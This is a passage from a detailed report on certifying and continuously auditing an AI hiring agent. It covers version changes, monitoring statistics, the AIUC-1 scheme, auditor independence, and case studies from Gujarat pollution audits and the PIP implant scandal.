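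A private scheme for the hiring agent could start with one planned change, a switch to the supplier's next model. The certification body would approve the test in advance. The test would use 750 fresh applications from each group and the same threshold as before, and would compare the new version with both version 4.2 and the version in use. If the new version passed, the certificate would extend to it. The firm would also need the supplier to agree to keep the old model available until the tests were over, and for some time afterwards in case the firm had to switch back.

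### Five changes to the hiring agent

Suppose the firm has also bought a private certificate that covers version 4.2 of the agent for English-language applications for shop jobs. The certificate lists the model, instructions and tools that make up version 4.2. The certification scheme has no provision for planned changes and requires the firm to report every new version. In the table, R marks an answer that follows from a rule or from the wording of a certificate, and J marks a judgement.

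| Change | Organisation certificate | System certificate | What to assess or test again | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New base model from the supplier | Holds (R) | Does not cover the new version (R) | Risks and impacts (R); all the scheme's criteria (J) | System certifier (R); customers (J) |
| Retraining on last year's applications | Holds (R); the statement of applicability may need revising (J) | Does not cover the new version (R) | Risks and impacts, if the change is significant (R); accuracy and selection rates on applications not used in training (J) | System certifier (R); organisation certifier if the statement changes (J) |
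| Edited instructions | Holds (R) | Does not cover the new version (R) | The same random applications with the old and new instructions (J) | System certifier (R) |
| New tool that searches the web for applicants | Holds (R) | Does not cover the new version (R) | Risks and impacts (R); all criteria, privacy, and hostile text on web pages (J) | System certifier (R); applicants, under data-protection law (R); customers (J) |
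| Use by a retailer in Germany | Holds for the head office (R); a new office needs a wider scope (R) | Covers version 4.2, but not for German-language applications (R) | Impacts on German applicants (J); accuracy and selection rates in German (J) | Organisation certifier if sites or activities change (R); the EU database, which lists countries of sale (R) |

The organisation certificate stays valid through all five changes because it does not depend on a particular version of the agent. Even if the firm handles a change badly, the certificate remains valid until it expires or the certification body acts. If an auditor later found that the firm had released the web-search tool without assessing its risks, the auditor would record a nonconformity, but by then the agent might have been using the tool for a year.

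Retraining could make the organisation certificate out of date in a less visible way. If the firm had left out some controls on training data because it only bought models, it would now need them. It would then have to issue version 4 of its statement of applicability, while the certificate still cited version 3. The safest course is to tell the certification body at once rather than wait for the next audit.

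The system certificate is stricter than necessary for edited instructions. Correcting a spelling mistake creates a new version, as does telling the agent to prefer applicants with recent shop experience. The scheme owner could allow a short comparison for minor edits and require the full test only if recommendations changed. The firm should run the comparison even if an edit looks harmless.

The AI Act's test does not automatically settle whether any of the five changes is a substantial modification. The web-search tool is the clearest candidate, because it brings in new data and new ways to manipulate the agent. A new base model may also qualify if the firm did not plan for it. Use in Germany is harder to classify, since the firm may not have changed any code. But the intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, so if the documentation mentions only English-language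 applications, the firm would do well to repeat the assessment.

Sometimes the tests have to change even though the agent stays the same. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda for machines such as driverless vehicles, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend updating and numbering the versions of a component's specifications, along with its model, data and conditions of use. They list certification over a system's whole life as an open research problem. A 2025 test set for the hiring agent may contain few applications written with AI, while nearly all the applications that shops receive in 2028 may be written that way. Version 4.2 could pass the old test again and still serve the retailer badly.

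## Auditing continuously

The supplier may replace the hiring agent's model three or four times between two surveillance audits, and the certification body will review those changes only at the next audit. A continuous audit, in which frequent checks determine whether the certificate stays in force, shortens that delay.

The word "continuous" is a slight exaggeration. *EMERALD* (2025), which describes a European research project on certifying cloud services, starts its definition with gathering data "at discrete intervals with sufficient frequency". The interval might be four hours for a security setting and a week for the hiring agent.

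If the hiring firm's own monitoring shows that the agent's error rate has doubled overnight, the firm decides whether to tell customers. A continuous audit takes that decision away from the firm. Knoblauch's white paper from the EU-SEC research project, *Continuous auditing certification*, distinguishes three arrangements by who carries out the assessment. The table adds the yearly surveillance audit for comparison.

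| Arrangement | Interval | Who collects and judges the data | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous self-assessment | Short | The company | None, since there is no certificate |
| Yearly surveillance audit | About 12 months | The certification body, from a sample | The body keeps, suspends or withdraws it after the visit |
| Certificate plus continuous self-assessment | Short, between ordinary audits | An auditor at the audits, the company in between | Depends on the company reporting its own failures |
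| Continuous certification | Short | An independent auditor controls both the audit and the checks that follow | A lasting failure ends it |

### Cloud services and the EU-SEC project

Much of the groundwork for continuous auditing comes from cloud computing. *Dynamic Certification of Cloud Services* (Windhorst and Sunyaev, 2013) argues that certifiers designed their static, manual procedures for traditional IT, whereas cloud services grow, shrink and move between locations automatically. *Trust is Good, Control is Better* (Lins, Schneider and Sunyaev, 2018) argues that a certificate lasting several years may not be reliable if the service keeps changing, so auditors should check selected criteria continuously. *Designing Monitoring Systems for Continuous Certification of Cloud Services* (Lins, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) derives requirements and design guidelines for the monitoring systems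 that such audits need.

EU-SEC, a project with European Union funding, turned the idea into a procedure. CaixaBank, the Spanish bank that led its work on finance, lists the other partners as the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association), the cloud provider Fabasoft, the research institute Fraunhofer and the auditors Nixu and PricewaterhouseCoopers, among others. Pannetrat (2020), in *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Certification*, describes the procedure for the Alliance:

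1. An auditor carries out an ordinary third-party audit of the cloud provider.
2. The provider draws up a "continuous certification target". This is a list of security objectives, each with a frequency, such as a check every four hours. The provider also chooses the tools that will do the checking.
3. The auditor confirms that the list covers enough of the certified system and that the tools are trustworthy and suitable.
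4. The Alliance enters the service in a public registry.
5. The tools send their results to the Alliance automatically. From time to time, the auditor checks that nobody has tampered with them.
6. If a result is bad or does not arrive, the provider has a fixed period to put things right. After that, the Alliance removes the service from the registry.

A missing report has the same effect as a bad one, so a provider gains nothing by disconnecting the tools when problems appear. Any scheme would benefit from adopting this rule.

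The registry does not publish details of failures, because attackers could use them. Customers therefore learn when a system is removed, but not when it has a fault that the provider still has time to fix. This is too much secrecy in the case of the hiring agent, because a retailer who knew of an open fault could have recruiters read every rejection until the provider had fixed it. The registry could display "under review" without giving technical details.

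EU-SEC tried the procedure on a cloud service for CaixaBank. Pannetrat reports that the pilot showed the procedure is feasible. According to the project's summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the framework covers the requirements of sectors such as banking. Both accounts come from people who built the framework. A pilot with one bank shows that tools can report to a registry on time, but not that continuous audits find faults that yearly audits would miss.

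Lins (2017), in *The Effect of Continuous Cloud Service Certification on Cloud Service Customers*, described continuous certification as underexplored and evaluated only in trials. Research projects were still working on it years later. One was MEDINA, which Suhonen and Martínez (2024) discuss from the security auditor's side in *Continuous Auditing and Continuous Certification of Cloud Services in MEDINA*, and a later one was EMERALD.

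According to Pannetrat, one of the biggest difficulties is turning the criteria into something a machine can check. For example, no tool can directly measure whether a company meets the requirement to define business continuity plans and test them regularly, but a tool can count how many trial backup restorations succeed each week. That count covers only part of the requirement, because a company could restore every backup and still have a plan that names a crisis manager who has left.

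### From a criterion to a suspension

For the hiring agent, the scheme owner would look for a metric, an interval and a threshold for each criterion. The entries here are invented.

| Criterion | Metric | Interval | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with a career gap go to a recruiter | Failures among 700 test applications | Weekly | Five failures |
| The firm assesses the risks of a new model before using it | Models in use without a recorded assessment | Daily | One model |
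| The agent recommends group B at no less than 0.8 times the rate for group A | Ratio of selection rates among real applicants | Quarterly | Measured ratio below 0.8 |
| Staff answer complaints within 30 days | Complaints older than 30 days | Weekly | One complaint |
| Engineers understand the changes they approve | None | Yearly interview | The auditor's judgement |

The right interval between checks depends on how fast what is being checked can change and how fast data accumulates. A model can change overnight, and a program can check its version in seconds. The selection-rate ratio needs far more data. If 60 people from group B apply each week, it takes twelve and a half weeks to reach 750 applicants, and a weekly result would mostly reflect chance.

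The certification body must next secure the data feed. It can send the test applications itself through an ordinary customer account, so that the firm cannot easily pick them out. It has to rely on reports from the firm's servers for the model version, but it can inspect the reporting software, have each report signed and numbered so that gaps are visible, and compare the reports with what a customer's account displays. The retailer can supply its own count of complaints.

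A program can compare the results with the thresholds immediately. A person should check each alarm before anything happens to the certificate, because the cause may be trivial, such as a test file in a format that the agent has never accepted.

The scheme also needs deadlines. The certification body might have two working days to confirm an alarm and notify the firm, which then has ten days to correct the fault while the register displays "under review". If the fault remains on the eleventh day, the certification body suspends the certificate. Faults that do immediate damage, such as exposing applicants' data to the public, should lead to immediate suspension. If the scheme owner does not set these deadlines in advance, the certification body will have to negotiate them with the client that pays it.

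### How much sooner a weekly check finds a fault

Suppose each test application contains a career gap, and the agent should pass it to a recruiter. The agent fails to do so in 0.1 per cent of cases, which the scheme allows. Then an update raises the failure rate to 1 per cent. The firm's customers together receive 2,000 real applications with a career gap each week, so the update harms 18 more people a week.

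If the update can come at any time, the mean wait until the next check is half the interval:

| Checks | Mean wait | Additional people harmed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 26 weeks | 468 |
| Quarterly | 6.5 weeks | 117 |
| Weekly | About half a week | About 10 |

The first two rows assume that the check always finds the fault. This makes the yearly audit of an organisation look more effective than it is, because the auditors may not test the agent at all.

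A weekly check brings a problem of its own. The certification body draws 700 test applications at random each week and raises an alarm at three failures. With a failure rate of p, the probability of exactly k failures is

C(700, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁷⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(700, k) is the number of ways to choose k applications out of 700. At the tolerated rate of 0.1 per cent, the agent has no failures in 49.6 per cent of weeks, one in 34.8 per cent and two in 12.2 per cent. That leaves about 3.4 per cent of weeks with three or more, which are false alarms. At the higher rate of 1 per cent, the agent averages seven failures a week, and the check detects the change in about 97 per cent of weeks.

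Both figures look good for a single week, but the certification body repeats the check 52 times a year, so the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.9659⁵², or about 84 per cent. An agent that never got worse would still set off an alarm in most years, and sometimes two or three. Careful firms would leave the scheme if every alarm led to suspension, but the certification body's staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously if none did.

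Raising the threshold helps a great deal. So does a second sample:

| Rule for the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Chance of detecting a rise to 1% at the first weekly check |
|---|---|---|
| Three failures | 84% | 97% |
| Four failures | 26% | 92% |
| Five failures | 4% | 83% |
| Three failures, then three more in a fresh sample of 700 | 6% | 94% |

The second sample adds little work, since an unchanged agent would need it only about twice a year. With a threshold of five, the check misses more bad updates on the first attempt but finds 97 per cent of them within two weeks.

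These rules are worse at detecting slow deterioration. If the failure rate rises slowly to 0.3 per cent, the agent reaches five failures in only about 6 per cent of weeks, and detection takes 16 weeks on average. The rules discard each week's count before the next week begins, even though five weeks with two or three failures each would be good evidence of a change.

### Sequential tests

A sequential test keeps that evidence. The certification body starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every test application:

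- After a failure, it multiplies the score by 3, because a failure is three times as likely at a rate of 0.3 per cent as at 0.1 per cent.
- After a success, it multiplies the score by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998, because successes are slightly less likely at the higher rate.

While the true rate stays at 0.1 per cent, the two factors balance, so the expected score after each test equals the score before it. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however many tests follow and however often somebody checks. The ordinary weekly threshold has no such guarantee, because each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

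A single score works badly over a long period. After six good months it is close to zero, and if the agent then gets worse, the score takes many weeks to recover. The certification body can therefore start a new score every week and keep the old ones running. To hold the chance of a false alarm in the year to 5 per cent, it divides that 5 per cent equally among the 52 scores, so each must reach 52 ÷ 0.05 = 1,040 to trigger an alarm.

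With this rule, a rise to 0.3 per cent triggers an alarm after about nine weeks on average, instead of 16. A jump to 1 per cent usually triggers one within two weeks, slightly later than under the rules in the table. A scheme could run a sequential test alongside a weekly threshold, as long as the two share the yearly allowance for false alarms.

The allowance for false alarms also has to cover everything the scheme monitors. If ten unrelated metrics each have a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about a third.

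### Changed applications without known answers

Unlike test applications, most real ones have no known right answer. The retailer learns only after some months whether a recruit was any good, and it never learns how the people it rejected would have done. But the certification body can still check whether the applications have changed since the initial audit. If they have, its earlier tests may no longer apply.

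Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways of detecting such changes without using the correct answers. They altered standard collections of images, varying the type and strength of the change and the share of images affected. Each method reduced each image to a few numbers, then tested statistically whether the new images differed from the old. Using the outputs of an already trained classifier as those numbers worked best.

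For the hiring agent, the equivalent is to compare its recommendations or internal scores over time. Suppose it recommended 30 per cent of 1,000 applications at the initial audit and 38 per cent of the latest 1,000. The difference is almost four standard errors, far too large for chance, but the test cannot show which kind of change caused it. Applicants may have started writing with AI, in a style the agent scores highly, or the retailer may have raised its wages and attracted better applicants.

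Such an alarm should therefore lead to a closer look, not a suspension. Experienced recruiters could judge a random sample of the new applications and compare their verdicts with the agent's. The method can also miss a real decline. If a new model makes worse choices among the same kinds of applicants while recommending as many as before, comparing applications or overall recommendation rates may reveal nothing. Rabanser and colleagues also ranked methods using images they had altered themselves, so the ranking may not carry over to job applications.

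### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is the best-known attempt to build frequent testing into a certificate for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for certified agents, launched it in 2025, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The hiring agent could apply for the certificate, since *AIUC-1 Certification*, by the certificate holder Fin, lists agents that score or interview job candidates among the systems that can be certified.

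An AIUC-1 certificate usually covers a particular product, not the whole company. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, written for the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, counts 51 requirements and 130 controls in the standard, half of them mandatory and half dependent on what the agent does. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 edition. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so a buyer should ask which edition applied.

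| Area | Examples of what the company must do |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Keep one customer's data from reaching another; restrict the agent to data that its task needs |
| Security | Test resistance to hostile inputs; stop the agent from exceeding its permissions |
| Safety | Test before release; flag risky outputs for human review |
| Reliability | Prevent invented statements and unauthorised use of connected software |
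| Accountability | Plan for failures; check the model supplier; keep logs; name who approves changes |
| Society | Guard against use for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm |

*What is AIUC-1* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, divides the initial work into four steps. First, AIUC helps the company identify gaps in its policies, documents and safeguards. Second, it helps the company close them. Third, AIUC runs hostile scenarios against the agent in production, looking for invented statements, leaks, unsafe actions and harmful outputs. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company conforms. The process typically takes four to eight weeks. Fin adds that only AIUC can issue the certificate. Because AIUC also helps prepare the client and tests the agent, this raises questions about its independence.

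BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers the audit of policies, processes and operational controls. Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had become a fully accredited assessor. The accreditation comes from AIUC, not from a national accreditation body.

The certificate lasts 12 months. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a consultancy's summary, sets out what outsiders must test again at least every three months:

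- harmful outputs, including bias, deception and high-risk advice;
- outputs outside the agent's purpose;
- other high-risk outputs that the company has defined;
- invented statements;
- unauthorised actions through connected software.

The auditor checks the rest only once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance lets certified companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its registry, and its press release (2026) describes the same schedule of quarterly adversarial tests and an annual review of operational, legal and technical controls.

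The quarterly interval is much shorter than the one ISO/IEC 42001 requires, though still much longer than a week, and the tests examine the agent's behaviour instead of the firm's paperwork. If the firm changed the model a week after a quarterly test, customers could use the new version for almost three months before an outsider tested it. Until then, they would depend on the firm's own testing. AIUC-1 requires this testing before release for changes that need formal approval, and the firm itself documents which changes those are.

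The list also leaves a gap for hiring. It lists bias as a type of harmful output, but an agent can produce polite text and still recommend candidates from group B at half the rate of group A. The retailer would have to ask whether the tests measured the ratio of selection rates between the groups.

CompliancePoint and Fin both say that the certificate stays valid only if the tests take place. Neither gives a pass mark or describes what happens after a poor result. A duty to test is a process criterion, so an agent could meet it while getting worse every quarter. Zeltser advises buyers to request the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Fin also calls the certification a point-in-time assessment.

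### Who holds AIUC-1, and with what results

Many holders advertise being the first of their kind to obtain the certificate. Fieldguide (2026) announced in May that it was the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to do so, after an audit by Schellman. ElevenLabs describes itself as the first voice-AI company. KPMG (2026) and AIUC jointly announced in August that KPMG was the first of the four largest accounting firms, with a certificate for one product, aIQ Capture. Their announcement lists Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. In November, BlackLine became the first certified "agentic financial operations platform", according to Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC has also partnered with the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, as Bramwell (2026) reported in October in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*.

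Two of these holders report how many tests AIUC ran. ElevenLabs reports 5,835 across 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 each, and KPMG reports more than 900. Neither company's announcement gives the number of tests the agent failed. Limebear writes that the scheme produces pass and fail rates for each category, so a customer can ask for them.

A certificate can also build on another company's work. According to Limebear, businesses that build an agent on the ElevenLabs platform start with up to 75 per cent of the requirements already met. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it certified its voice agent in four weeks, and setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. This reuse saves work and is sensible if the platform does handle the risks those requirements cover. But one bad change to the platform could affect many certified agents, so customers' agents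 should be tested again when the platform owner updates it.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a failed quarterly test under AIUC-1, or of a suspended or withdrawn certificate. The scheme is young, and its certificate holders may have done well. But if nobody publishes failures, outsiders cannot tell whether all clients pass or the scheme never enforces its rules. A yearly count of failed tests, suspensions and withdrawals, without names if necessary, would show which is true.

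### Widening the permitted use

Continuous evidence can also justify extending a certificate to new uses or contexts. In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and Topcu (2023) propose certifying a system for specific pairs of a use and a context, starting with those where the evidence is good and revising the list as evidence grows. Their proposal is meant for machines such as driverless vehicles, whose surroundings nobody can specify completely enough in advance for a fixed set of pre-release tests to cover every situation.

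The hiring agent might go through these stages:

| Stage | Permitted use | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | English-language applications for shop jobs; a recruiter reads every rejection | 3,000 rejections in a row without a serious error |
| 2 | The same jobs; a recruiter reads a random fifth of the rejections | Six months without a confirmed alarm |
| 3 | Warehouse jobs as well, with a recruiter again reading every rejection for those | The stage 1 test, repeated for warehouse jobs |

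The evidence from stage 1 supports an error rate of no more than about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but only for shop jobs. This limit comes from a rule of thumb, which is to divide 3 by the number of tests. Even years of good results on shop jobs would be little evidence of how the agent treats a forklift driver's application.

Staged permission also partly solves the problem of unknown answers, because the recruiters who read the rejections supply those answers as part of their work. If the retailer stopped all human reading in stage 2 to save money, it would lose this evidence just when the agent had the most freedom. This is why recruiters still read a random fifth of the rejections in the table's stage 2.

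Under such a scheme, the firm will eagerly gather evidence that could expand its market but will be slower to report anything that could shrink it. A confirmed alarm should therefore narrow the permitted use automatically, while widening it should require a decision by the certification body.

### Client-controlled data, unmeasurable criteria and cost

A client that supplies the data can also manipulate it, by leaving out unfavourable records or by sending the certification body's test applications to a better version of the agent than customers get. Carmakers did something similar with software that recognised emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. Continuous collection makes this worse in one respect, because a program that checks a false feed every hour produces thousands of reassuring results.

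How much a continuous audit relies on the firm's data depends on the metric. The certification body can run its own tests of behaviour that anyone with an account can observe. For internal matters, such as whether anyone assessed a new model, it has to use the firm's records. EU-SEC's integrity checks protect the tools but cannot show that the tools receive complete data. Comparing the data feed with customers' counts helps, as do unannounced visits. A scheme should label each metric by who controls its source, so that buyers can see how much depends on trusting the firm.

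Some criteria are harder to audit continuously because no tool can measure them, such as whether engineers understand their product or whether a manager would dare to withdraw it. Knoblauch's design lets people read documents and examine procedures less often than the automated checks run, and Pannetrat intends continuous audits to complement traditional certification, not replace it. People may still focus on whatever appears on a screen. If the screen shows no problems with backups and response times, they could overlook that nobody has asked about career breaks since the initial audit. The register should therefore keep the criteria that tools can't measure and show when a person last checked each one.

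The cost depends mainly on who judges the results. A program can check each week whether 700 test applications reached a recruiter, and running 36,400 of them a year is a modest expense for a software company. If a person had to spend three minutes on each one, the weekly check would take 35 hours. A 120-person firm could sensibly have a few behaviours tested automatically every week, a small random sample judged by people each quarter, and everything else checked at a yearly visit. A firm that changes its agent only twice a year may not need the weekly tests if it tests each new version before release and checks between releases that neither the model nor the applications have changed.

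## Checking that the certifier is independent and competent

The retail chain never meets the people who audited the hiring firm. It has to trust that they knew enough about AI to notice a bad answer, and that they would have recorded a major nonconformity even at the risk of losing a client. Accreditation gives the retailer some reason to believe both, but it is better evidence of the auditors' competence than of their independence.

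### How accreditation works

A certification body needs a separate accreditation for each kind of certificate, so accreditation for ISO 9001 does not extend to ISO/IEC 42001. The assessment starts with a review of documents. NABCB, the Indian accreditation board, uses a checklist of the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006. The applicant writes beside each clause which of its procedures covers the requirement, and the assessors mark yes or no and add comments.

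Assessors then visit the applicant's office, read the files of finished audits and accompany its auditors to a client. This last step, called witnessing, is the only one in which assessors see an audit take place. It is good evidence of the auditors' competence, but less so of how they usually work, because they know they are being watched. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, requires assessors to return at least every two years.

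Certification bodies pay for accreditation, so accreditation bodies depend on the organisations they check. European Union law reduces this dependence. Each member state has a single national accreditation body, which may not work for profit or compete with certification bodies, and a certification body normally has to apply in its own country. The United States has several accreditation bodies, so an applicant that finds one too strict can try another. A company can also issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without accreditation.

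### Rules on independence

If the hiring firm asks its accredited certification body to help write its AI policy, the body has to refuse. ISO/IEC 42006 bars it from advising its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and from serving as a client's external data protection officer. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if the work is called an "inspection" or "assessment".

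ISO/IEC 17021-1 deals with earlier ties between a certification body and its client mainly through waiting periods. If the body has done internal audits for the client, it should wait two years before certifying the system it audited. The same period applies to an auditor who used to advise the client, and to a client that was advised by a consultancy linked to the certification body.

The certification body's staff may still teach public courses that contain only general information, and auditors may point out opportunities for improvement without recommending a specific solution. For example, an auditor may say that the test data contains few applications with career breaks. She may not advise the client to add 200 of them using a particular software tool, because at the next year's audit she would be judging her own idea.

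ISO/IEC 42006 also prohibits outsourcing an audit to another company. Hiring freelance auditors on individual contracts does not count as outsourcing, but the auditors must disclose any past relationship with the client. A certification body may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper if the client hired a particular consultancy.

The certification body must carry insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover. It covers failures in the client's management system that bear on the certification. According to a note in the standard, this is not product liability cover, so a rejected applicant should not expect it to pay for the agent's mistakes.

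### Rules on competence

| | Minimum under ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|
| Education | University level or equivalent |
| Work experience | Four years full-time in information technology or data protection, and one year related to AI systems |
| Training | 24 hours, including audits of AI management systems |
| Earlier audits | Ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years, under a more experienced auditor |
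| Team leaders, in addition | Active participation in every stage of at least three management-system audits, with experience under an auditor who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits |

The last requirement was hard to meet when the standard was new, because hardly anyone had conducted three such audits. A temporary rule lets team leaders use three information-security audits under ISO/IEC 27001 instead, for up to two years after the year of publication, 2025. Someone who had never audited an AI management system could therefore have led the hiring firm's audit in June 2026. That person would know how to follow a change through the records, but might not ask how many applicants over 55 were in the bias test.

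The team as a whole must also know about bias, data quality and impact assessment, and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. These requirements are sensible, but most of the measurable ones concern time spent. Someone with four years in network support and one year on a chatbot project meets the work experience requirement but may never have calculated a confidence interval. The certification body must watch new auditors at work before authorising them, and the value of that check depends heavily on whether the observer could spot a weak statistical test.

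### The client chooses and pays

Under all these rules, the hiring firm still chooses and pays its certification body. It can get quotes from three bodies and pick the one with a reputation for quick, pleasant audits. If the auditor grades the missing risk assessments as a major nonconformity, the firm has to pay for extra work and may miss the retailer's deadline. It can then switch to another certification body for the next cycle. The retailer and the applicants, who would benefit from a strict audit, are not the certification body's customers.

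ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that payment by the client is a potential threat to impartiality. It requires the certification body to identify such threats, consult interested parties and document how it reduces them, but the client still pays. This can influence even an honest auditor, who may resolve each doubtful point in the client's favour and believe each time that she is being reasonable.

### The Gujarat experiment

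The best evidence on whether different incentives would help comes from pollution control. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator.

The system already had safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to practise. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than it usually cost to take the readings properly, so some auditors probably did not take them all.

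Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test another arrangement for two years. All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. Half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

1. The plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
2. The auditor received a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
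3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to re-check a random sample of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Each had a 20 per cent chance of a re-check.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

Under the old rules, re-checks showed that 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they made fewer false reports under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

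About six months after the last audit, a separate survey found that average pollution from these plants had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old rules. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. They introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Their non-experimental evidence suggests that linking pay to accuracy helped apart from the other changes.

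The explanation for false audits in Gujarat probably applies to AI certification better than the remedy does. Gujarat limited repeat business, required auditors to be approved and could take away their licences, much like the safeguards around AI certificates, yet more than a quarter of audits were still false. ISO/IEC 42006 also sets a minimum number of audit days, which the Gujarat market lacked. This makes it harder to win a client by offering an audit too short to be real.

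Re-checks work well for system certificates because a second laboratory can run the same version of the hiring agent on a fresh random sample of applications and compare the selection rates. This could be more precise than the re-checks by the engineers in Gujarat, since a stored version of the agent stays the same while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. An organisation audit doesn't produce a comparable measurement, and two auditors may honestly disagree about whether a nonconformity is minor or major.

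AI certification mostly lacks two other conditions that were present in Gujarat. Plants there could not escape an assigned auditor, because the regulator could close a plant that submitted no audit and have its water and electricity disconnected. The hiring firm, by contrast, can drop a voluntary certificate or choose another scheme. Gujarat's regulator also received the readings and punished bad ones, whereas the retailer usually sees only that a certificate exists. More honest audits would therefore improve AI products less than they improved the plants in Gujarat, unless someone acted on the findings.

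### AIUC-1 and its owner

AIUC has more roles in its AIUC-1 scheme than the certification bodies above could have in theirs. It writes the criteria, helps clients meet them, tests their agents, issues the certificates, sells insurance for certified agents and accredits the outside firms that audit the evidence.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser considers this chain of incentives the scheme's most consequential weakness. He also cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that the combination creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the scheme to credit rating, where the issuer of a bond pays for its own rating. He considers this one reason ratings were too generous before the 2008 financial crisis.

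Research that Duflo and colleagues summarise supports the comparison. Strobl and Xia studied companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

AIUC's founders reply, according to Zeltser, that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. This is a real difference from a rating agency, which does not pay when a bond it rated highly defaults. How much it helps depends on several things:

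- **Who buys insurance.** A certified agent without AIUC's insurance costs AIUC nothing in claims when it fails.
- **Which harms lead to claims.** A leak of customer data probably will. An applicant whom the hiring agent wrongly passes over seldom finds out, so the insurer may never hear of the mistake.
- **What the business earns.** Suppose a doubtful agent brings in $60,000 a year in fees and premiums and has a 3 per cent chance of causing a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $30,000, so certifying the agent is still profitable.
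- **Who bears the loss.** If AIUC passes most of the risk on to other insurers, their claims departments will feel a bad certificate more than AIUC does.

Some of the roles that AIUC combines are commonly combined elsewhere. LNE, the French laboratory, also publishes its own criteria for AI processes, audits against them and decides on the certificates. Helping clients close gaps is harder to defend, because accredited certifiers of both management systems and products are not allowed to advise the clients they certify. When AIUC has advised a client, its testers have an interest in finding that the advice worked.

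The outside auditor provides some protection. Schellman, the first audit firm in the scheme, describes itself as an independent assessor that does no consulting. However, the client chooses the auditor from firms that AIUC approves, and AIUC supplies the test results. AIUC could remove much of the objection if it left closing the gaps to other companies and let an outside laboratory repeat a random sample of its quarterly tests.

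### PIP: a certifier that announced its visits

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants in many countries until 2010. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, the German testing company that now also has an AI safety scheme for the Chinese market. PIP had approval for implants with medical-grade silicone but filled many with a cheaper industrial gel. An estimated 300,000 or more women received the company's implants.

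TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, according to the facts before the EU's Court of Justice in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. It never inspected the business records or had the implants tested during that period. PIP's founder told police that staff hid the industrial gel before the visits. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and a court in Marseille convicted the founder in 2013.

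The Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law then in force placed no general duty on a notified body to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. The body did have to act if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. French courts reached different conclusions about negligence, and a Paris appeal court found against TÜV Rheinland in 2021. The company has maintained that it was itself a victim of PIP's deception.

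The known facts of the case suggest a weak procedure at least as much as a captive certifier, although it is often cited as an example of capture. Even a fully independent auditor would probably have missed the gel if they had announced every visit and read only what the client provided. The EU's 2017 medical-device regulation now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests of sample devices. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies includes periodic audits and optional tests, but no compulsory unannounced visits.

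Invoices for silicone could have exposed PIP, and the hiring firm's auditor can make a similar check with the model supplier's bills. If the firm claims to run its agent on the supplier's best model, the monthly bill should list that model and roughly the expected amount of use. A bill for a cheaper model would be hard to reconcile with the firm's claim.

### Delve: allegations about a compliance platform

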